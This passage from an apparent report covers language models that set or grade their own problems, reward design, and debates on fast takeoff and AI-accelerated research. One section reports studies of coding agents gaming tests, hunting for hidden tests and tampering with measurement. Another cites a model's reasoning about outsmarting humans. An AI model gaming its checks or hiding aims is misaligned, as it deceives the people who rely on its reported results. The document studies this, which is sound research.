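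A limited supply of problems could also raise the amount of compute needed for further gains. A Hex program gets a stronger opponent whenever it improves, but Khatri and colleagues trained their model on the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems again and again. They dropped problems the model had learned to solve and had no harder ones to replace them.

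## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2: models that set or grade their own problems

A model that runs out of problems can keep training if it can write new ones. In Go, a program gets harder games as its opponent improves, and the rules always determine the winner correctly. Researchers have looked for ways to give language models both increasingly hard problems and reliable grading. In some projects, a model writes problems and a computer checks the answers. In others, the model also supplies the answers or grades whole proofs.

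### Absolute Zero: puzzles checked by running code

In May 2025, Zhao, Wu and colleagues published *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a language model learns from programming puzzles that it writes itself. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the input 3 into the output 7. The model practises three kinds of task:

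1. In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
2. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
3. In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes the program. The other half tests whether its program works in general.

The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output, so the recorded answer doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The researchers then showed the model some of its earlier puzzles and told it to write different ones.

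The model then attempts each puzzle several times. Its reward for writing the puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved once earns 0.875. The reward is highest for puzzles that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

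The next table shows average scores on standard programming and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in programming | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

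Larger Qwen models gained more, mostly in mathematics, although they had trained only on code. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. Those problems were all mathematical, and the earlier model still did better in mathematics, scoring 41.6 compared with 39.1 for Absolute Zero.

Learning to write better puzzles contributed little. In a separate experiment, the full method raised an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, while training it only to solve puzzles raised the score to 45.4.

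Absolute Zero also started from models that had already learned from human text and code. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) try to do without that earlier training as well. Their generator searches for programs whose output is at the limit of what a second model can predict, and the second model learns to predict it. Neither model trains on natural data. Cowsik and Dolev call the work an initial proof of concept.

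Zhao and colleagues also reported a safety concern. In its reasoning, the Llama model wrote about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and saw several similar cases. A strange sentence from a small model is weak evidence of a hidden aim, but the training did nothing to discourage such reasoning because it checked only the format and the final answer.

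### Valid problems that teach nothing

A reliable checker can't guarantee that a problem is worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a much longer experiment, in which Lean checked the proofs. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter prover, the Solver, tried to prove 3,323 theorems. Another copy, the Conjecturer, wrote easier theorems related to those the Solver had not yet proved.

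When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the Solver succeeded, it learned to write long, convoluted theorems. Over 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". They were difficult enough to earn a reward, but they didn't help the Solver prove the original theorems.

The researchers therefore added a third copy, the Guide, which scored each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to its target. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the Solver kept improving for 200 rounds and proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model because it made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and learned from its successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison, and its estimated ceiling was 7% lower.

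People still helped decide what makes a good problem. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems generated in a long trial run, then wrote the Guide's instructions so that it would give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they had found.

Go avoids this difficulty because a player can't rewrite the game to make it artificially hard. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) similarly argues that self-play stalls in language because a model that writes questions has no equivalent of a game's rules, which fix the legal moves and the goal. In the paper's experiments, the problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, even though their wording still looked varied by standard measures.

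*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea that a prover could improve a great deal by training on self-set theorems. It treats theorems as points in a network, with related theorems linked. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result also assumes that a trained prover can reliably extend what it has learned to nearby theorems, which is the hard part in practice.

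### R-Zero: the majority answer counts as correct

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, August 2025) uses two copies of the same model and no outside checker. The Challenger writes a mathematics problem, the Solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

If a is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2·|a − 0.5|

minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree. In each round, the Challenger trains first and then writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which three to seven answers agree, and the Solver trains on them with GRPO, using the majority answers as labels.

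Huang and colleagues tried this on four models, and all of them improved in each of the first three rounds, by 2 to 6.5 points in total. They ran a fourth round with Qwen3-4B-Base and had other models check the labels.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven mathematics tests | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
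| Labels correct, according to Gemini | – | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

The first round produced most of the gain, and almost half of that came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On the two AIME tests, the model averaged 8.5% both at the start and after three rounds. R-Zero therefore made this model more reliable on easier problems without helping it on the hardest ones. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did gain 2.5 points on the AIME.

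Unlike in Absolute Zero, training the problem writer made a clear difference. With problems from an untrained Challenger, the 4-billion-parameter Solver reached only 44.4. The problems also became harder, as intended. The round 1 Solver scored 59% on the first round's problems and 47% on the third round's. But harder problems made the majority answer less reliable. In Go, the result of a game is equally certain whether the players are strong or beginners.

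### How a vote can confirm a mistake

Suppose the Challenger writes this problem: "A shop raises a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?" A price of $100 goes up to $120 and then down to $96, so the final price is 4% lower. The Solver's ten answers are:

| Answer | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 1 | +0.82 |
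| 4% lower | 3 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 4% higher | 1 | 0 | −1.22 |

Six answers agree on the wrong result, so the system keeps the problem and the Challenger earns 0.8, before any penalty. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. If eight out of ten attempts give that same wrong answer next time, the system will leave the problem out as too easy, and the Solver will appear to have mastered it. Absolute Zero would have calculated 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 and rewarded the three correct answers.

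*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result. If training on a problem rewards the model for giving its most common answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why R-Zero improves even though some of the majority votes it trains on are wrong. A training step combines hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct labels tend to change the model in a common direction, while the effects of wrong ones mostly cancel because their directions are largely unrelated.

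To test this, Wilson and colleagues started with correct rewards and reversed some of them. They chose which to reverse either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. They then scored how closely the direction of the training step matched that of the step produced by the correct rewards. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated one, and a negative score means the step partly undoes the correct training.

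| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values slightly above 1 come from estimation error. Real majority votes scored 0.997 on the same model, so their mistakes behaved like random ones.

One wrong answer about a shop's prices would do little damage. But a model that adds successive percentages whenever it sees them would make the same mistake on many problems, and those errors would reinforce each other.

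Correct labels were still better over a whole training run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a model's majority answer on MATH rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with correct labels. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps add up slightly faster than random errors would.

R-Zero's decline also has causes other than wrong labels. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases. When they had a single model both write and solve the problems, its performance peaked after one round, and only 33% of its labels were correct by the third. They suggest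 that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

With longer training on majority votes, accuracy on new problems can collapse while agreement between answers suddenly jumps, as happened in runs described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to every problem, which made all its attempts agree and earned the full reward.

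### Attempts to keep the cycle going

Several later projects try to prevent R-Zero's decline. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the training data. *R-Diverse* (2026) aims for problems that differ in more than their wording. It reports improvement over five rounds, while R-Zero usually stalled or declined after three.

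π-Play, from April 2026, gets its answers from documents instead of a vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, train models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. An examiner model builds each question through a series of searches. For example, it might start with a river, find a city on it, find a scientist born in that city, and then ask which river flows through the scientist's birthplace. The record of its searches is the solution in reverse.

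A student model receives only the question. A teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also receives the search record. Training combines a reward for correct answers with on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student word by word. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Dr. Zero, a similar method without a teacher. The table shows the average score on seven tests.

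| Model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dr. Zero | 31.4 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | π-Play | 35.5 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dr. Zero | 36.4 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | π-Play | 37.8 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. Zero | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | π-Play | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

The teacher was useful because it saw the search record. A teacher that saw only the correct answer was no better than no teacher. But π-Play's main advantage over Dr. Zero was that it reached a similar level sooner. It led by up to four points after one round and by at most 1.6 after three. Zhang and colleagues report that further rounds added little or nothing, so better labels and more detailed feedback did not prevent an early plateau.

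Other projects have run into the same problem. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), systems that set their own tasks tend to improve quickly and then stall because the tasks become trivial or unsolvable. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research that treats collapse as the normal outcome unless the developers control which problems enter the training data and keep the rewards tied to reality. Bailey and colleagues used the Guide to control the problems and Lean to ground the rewards, and their run is the longest of the group.

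### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the grader

A vote works only for problems with short answers that a program can compare. It doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, November 2025) describes a model that grades proofs written in ordinary language.

DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Human experts graded a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two grades, so it earned 0.5 if it predicted 1 for a proof the expert had graded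 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward by predicting the right grade while listing errors that don't exist. The experts therefore also graded some of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these grades to train a second model to check whether the errors in a report were real. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The second model's average quality score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

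The verifier could now provide the reward for a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore made it grade each of its proofs, and split the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

If a proof is worthless, the model earns 0.24 for describing its flaws accurately and nothing for calling it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing flaws before it answers.

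As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, human experts labelled these with the help of the verifier's reports. Later, the researchers automated the process:

1. The verifier examines each proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports an error, several further checks vote on whether the error is real.
3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no check finds a real error, the proof gets full marks. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

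This is amplification and distillation applied to grading. Many slow checks produce a label, and the next verifier learns to give the same grade in one attempt. Human grading was essential to start the cycle, but automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two training iterations. Spot checks showed that the automatic ones agreed well with the experts.

Repeated checks are effective if their mistakes are independent. If one check has a 10% chance of catching a subtle gap, 64 checks have a 99.9% chance of catching it. But if the verifier always misses one kind of gap, 64 checks will miss it too. KataGo had this problem with rings of stones, because extra search relied on the same network that misjudged them.

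DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs for each of the hardest competition problems and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs.

| Competition | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
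| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results are more convincing than the paper's other comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. So a trained grader can support very strong results, at least where experts agree on what counts as a proof.

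*SCOPE* (2026) has a model set its own tasks where there is no single right answer, such as open-ended questions about a document. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a marking scheme for each task and grades the answers. Freezing the judge stops it from changing along with the model it grades, but it also can't get better at recognising good answers as that model improves.

### What an imperfect grader rewards

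A grader that makes few mistakes on easy problems can become unreliable as problems get harder, even if the grader doesn't change. Suppose it accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones, and the model writes 1,000 proofs.

| Proofs that are really correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 10 | 1% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
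| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |

On the hardest problems, most of the rewards go to wrong proofs. If these proofs have nothing in common, their effects may largely cancel, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes. But if many of them use the word "clearly" in place of a missing step, training will make the model do this more often. The grader will then accept more than 5% of wrong proofs, and its scores will rise even though the proofs are no better.

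Christiano's iterated amplification faces a similar risk, because it has no final score to expose a wrong answer. Christiano evidently wrote the reply in the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that calls AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" and gives this difference as part of the reason for his later experiments. DeepSeekMath-V2 falls between AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification, since its first grades came from experts and its last ones from the model.

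### Models that game their tests

Code seems better grounded, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But tests cover only some of what a program should do, and an agent may be able to read or change them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models on tasks whose tests they could cheat. Some never learned to cheat. The others began cheating when their real success rate levelled off or fell. The cheating also carried over to other programming tests, though less to the harder ones, where it was more difficult.

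The problem would be easy to overlook because cheating lets a model's measured score keep rising just when the model stops learning to solve the tasks.

Tests of finished models show that how often they cheat depends heavily on the opportunity. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had trained almost entirely on automatic rewards. Some agents interfered with how their performance was measured, as METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had reported for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Yet *SpecBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 gamed the tests in 84% of its runs on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks in writing fast GPU code, and GPT-5.1-Codex did so in 70.5%. On a different set of programming tasks, the average for the models tested was 44%.

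*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. In 57% of their decisions, judges classified the agent's solution as cheating. A prompt that stressed the need for valid results reduced this rate by only six percentage points, so the agents were not cheating simply because they didn't know what the researchers wanted. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary work, where nobody plants shortcuts.

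In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* reported that leading coding models still do this. Some looked in the project's history for a newer version of the code or the hidden tests, then searched system folders, installed packages and caches. Some identified the task as a benchmark and exploited it anyway. Developers use the same kind of hidden tests to reward coding agents during training, so training could reinforce a successful search for the tests as if it were a solution.

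Extra computation can make this worse. In *SpecBench*, the gap between an agent's score and the real quality of its work widened as the agent took more steps. In AlphaGo Zero, a longer search generally found better moves for the network to learn, but when an agent can cheat on its test, a longer attempt may find a better way to cheat. Distillation would then pass that on to the next model.

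## From Go to AI research: the argument for a fast takeoff

Coding agents now do part of the research behind new AI models. If agents took over most of that research and did it much faster than people, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less, which is called a fast takeoff. People began citing AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a fast takeoff the same month DeepMind announced it.

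### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had already spent years debating how fast a takeoff could be. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might improve so quickly that it got far ahead of everyone else, an event known as "foom". Hanson expected many companies to improve AI together, each supplying specialised components and knowledge of its own field.

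In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Hanson is right, no single system can improve very quickly, because it needs accumulated human knowledge and components from many companies.
2. AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned in centuries of playing Go, and played better than the programs that had used it.
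3. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, and one laboratory built it.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them. No program had to improve its own design for this to happen.
5. Therefore, a better and simpler design can produce very fast gains, even without self-improvement.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But people were learning within the same closed system and still needed centuries to develop their knowledge of the game. Someone might reply that the wider world contains facts that AI can't learn quickly however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky wanted people who relied on that assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

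Hanson's reply can be put in the same form:

1. The question is whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.
2. Computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data.
3. These tools have not added up to anything like human-level AI. Most problems need complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design.
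4. AlphaGo Zero is one more simple tool.
5. Therefore, it says very little about foom.

Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. He had also estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away.

That estimate now looks far too long, and language models have weakened Hanson's third premise. One general type of network, trained first to predict text and then on checked answers, can write programs, prove theorems and hold a conversation. In 2017, a reader who found Hanson's view more convincing said they would change their mind if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Today's agents are not exactly simple, but their range of abilities comes mostly from one model rather than thousands of separate components.

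Yudkowsky's second premise has not held for language models, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaStar, when trained without human games, had already done worse than StarCraft's "very easy" opponent. Even in Go, DeepMind built on network designs and search methods developed elsewhere, and KataGo's developer caught up within two years using a few dozen chips. Later results therefore support Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI can improve, but they also support Hanson's view of how much it draws on outside knowledge and tools.

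### Ord's ladder

Ord's 2025 essay for Forethought applied the precedent to language models. The starting model, M0, could be GPT-4o. Developers would amplify it with long hidden reasoning, as in o1, then train M1 to give the same final answers without the reasoning. M1 would be better than GPT-4o with the same compute per answer, and the developers could then amplify M1 the same way. Ord thought each round of this process might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs. Earlier self-improving systems had been limited to one game or one mental skill, but this one might improve its general intelligence.

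The experiments in earlier sections bear on most of the ways that Ord thought the ladder could fail.

| Possible failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Gains level off quickly | They did in R-Zero and π-Play. In larger models, reinforcement learning has kept adding ability, but at a rising cost |
| Each new model must be much larger | Larger networks helped in Connect Four and Pentago. There is no comparable test over many rounds with language models |
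| Each round takes too long | R1-Zero's rounds took 18 minutes, but software engineering tasks took too long to evaluate for DeepSeek to use many of them |
| The cycle needs too many rounds | AlphaGo Zero needed over a thousand, and R1-Zero about 650 |
| The engineering takes years | DeepSeek gave up on tree search, but simpler reinforcement learning worked |

Language models have kept improving despite these failures, but their developers have mostly used a different method from the one Ord described. Ord's M1 would answer immediately, while R1-Zero and its successors learned to reason for longer.

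The amount of computation a model needs per answer affects the speed of a takeoff. If a new model needs 100 times as much, the company that trained it can run only a hundredth as many copies on its chips. Ord points out that the first human-level systems might then cost more than the people whose work they could do. That would leave some time to study them before they changed the economy. If distillation removed the need for long reasoning, this delay would disappear.

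Ord also worried about secrecy. A company could take a model through many rounds of improvement without releasing the intermediate versions, and he reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed. The public and governments might then see nothing until the company released the final version.

### Where does the feedback come from?

In an online comment from January 2025, Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's main use for o1 was to produce training data for later models. Whenever o1 eventually reaches a right answer, OpenAI can cut the dead ends out of its reasoning and train the next model on the clean version. More search soon stops helping a fixed model, but the next model starts its search from better first guesses. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold its most expensive reasoning model at all, when it could have used the same computation to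 train a better one.

Branwen cautioned that nobody had yet shown far transfer, in which training on one kind of problem improves a model at very different ones. Without it, the new training might raise test scores once and then leave progress at its old pace. The later evidence is mixed. Absolute Zero's training on code also improved performance in mathematics, but the two subjects are closely related. Training on mathematics helped a Qwen model with the planning task BoxNet, though the model still usually failed.

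A commenter asked Branwen where the feedback came from. Chess and Go games have a winner, tests can check simple programs, and Lean can check formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for a summary of a book. A model might think about the summary for an hour and produce a worse one than its first attempt, and the training process could not detect the decline.

Someone suggested scoring a summary by how well a reader could reconstruct the book from it. Another suggested letting a second model judge the work, as in rStar-Math. The commenter replied that the cycle could then never get beyond the judge's knowledge, so some feedback had to come from outside. A third person said that in laboratory biology, an AI could make hundreds of predictions a day, but checking them could take months and cost far more than making them.

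DeepSeekMath-V2's trained grader has since resolved part of this objection for proofs in ordinary language. But its training started from human grades, and experts largely agree about what makes a proof correct, while they agree much less about which summary is best or which research idea deserves a year of work. A better grader also doesn't remove the biology objection, because that objection is about delay.

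### What companies have documented

DeepSeek has published clear examples of new models learning from older ones, in its accounts of how it trained R1 and V4.

Branwen's account of o1 and o3 is an inference. Ord mentions the same idea, but only as something others had suggested, and neither cites a description of the process by OpenAI. Branwen also claimed that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had kept a large model private and distilled it into a smaller one that it sold. That is also conjecture, and it would be a case of distilling down.

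DeepSeek's examples show that companies can distil back into a model of equal size. But R1 went through this step only once, and none of the examples shows a long series of such steps in which each model teaches a better one.

### Silver's new company

David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar and will lead it at Ineffable.

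The company wants to build AI that learns from its own experience. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June.

So far, Ineffable is evidence only of what Silver and the investors believe, not of whether the method works. The plan needs an environment that can give an AI varied experience and reliable rewards, as game software did for AlphaZero. Even that may not be enough, since AlphaStar had such an environment and still made little progress without human replays.

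Other founders and investors are betting more directly on AI that improves AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to apply its automated research system first to its own AI. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

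### Routes past human-level AI

In a 2026 essay, Google DeepMind researchers ask how AI might get from human level to superintelligence, which they describe as AI more capable than large organisations of people. The four routes they consider include the continued scaling of human-level systems, the invention of new kinds of AI, and recursive improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI.

They treat recursive improvement as a real possibility but expect several obstacles to affect its speed. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of the essay, describes three of these:

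- a shortage of data to learn from
- the speed of experiments in the physical world
- the difficulty of discovering new concepts from raw data

According to this summary, the researchers expect gradual development along several routes at once rather than a sudden explosion. AlphaGo Zero faced none of the three obstacles, because it made its own data, ran its experiments in software and needed no concepts beyond those contained in the rules and the board. AI research avoids most of the second obstacle, since its experiments run on computers, but it still faces the other two.

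### Improving the model and improving the method

"Self-improvement" can mean two things. A model can learn from its own improved answers while the training method stays fixed, as AlphaGo Zero did. In that case, only M changes in the first section's formula, M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(n))). AI can also improve the training method, for example by designing a better network, a faster search or a better way to choose problems, which changes "Distill" and "Amplify".

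The second process can continue after the first has levelled off. In Go, people carried it out: they designed better networks, and Wu reduced the computation needed with KataGo. AlphaGo Zero could not make these improvements because it could only choose moves. Jang's AutoGo is a small example of AI agents doing this kind of work in Go.

AlphaGo Zero shows how far a system can get by learning from its own improved outputs under very good conditions. Forecasts of a fast takeoff in 2026 depend mainly on AI systems helping with AI research. The first process contributes to the second, because reinforcement learning on checked programming tasks produces better coding agents, which then help researchers find better training methods. But the evidence that AI systems are helping with research in this way has to come from AI companies.

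### How much research agents can do

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) give its estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help:

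| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code can be tested, so a checkable result is evidently not enough to make a task easy for agents.

Better agents explain only part of the rise since March. Researchers also changed what they delegated, and may have learned which tasks agents do well. The success rate doesn't cover the tasks that researchers kept for themselves. In the September report, OpenAI found that planning and choosing research directions made up a very small share of the agents' output. People helped at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

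OpenAI's researchers still use the agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest use at $23,000. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. These figures measure activity, not useful results, and some researchers complained of poor judgement and "AI slop".

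The clearest sign that AI is improving the method comes from the ideas behind new models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, so a bias in its judgement could affect the result.

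### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence of how much faster the models are improving, which success at tasks doesn't show. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

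METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate depends on which models and tests the analysis includes. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The continued acceleration appears only when the analysis includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Ord had warned about this kind of hidden progress.

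Outsiders can't check the whole argument, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want to share information that could speed up other developers' work. METR's access still makes its estimate more valuable than a company's own claim. The result was also unexpected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

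In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Computing power or AI?

The 80% attribution is more doubtful than the speed-up itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

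software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI assistance has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. With the same computers, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. AI assistance alone then accounts for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share at Anthropic below half.

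METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli's point is about the compute used for research experiments, so both claims can be true. If Tadepalli is right, a takeoff would depend more on the supply of chips, and governments could slow it by limiting research compute.

Work that AI does not speed up imposes a similar limit. METR's Thomas Kwa modelled the overall speedup that Anthropic's researchers would get from faster coding, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader gave an extreme case in which half of the work is not coding and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output could then at most double, even if coding became instantaneous. In practice, the limit is less strict because researchers can replace some careful thinking with more attempts. Agents are also taking over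 work other than coding.

### AI research and the five conditions

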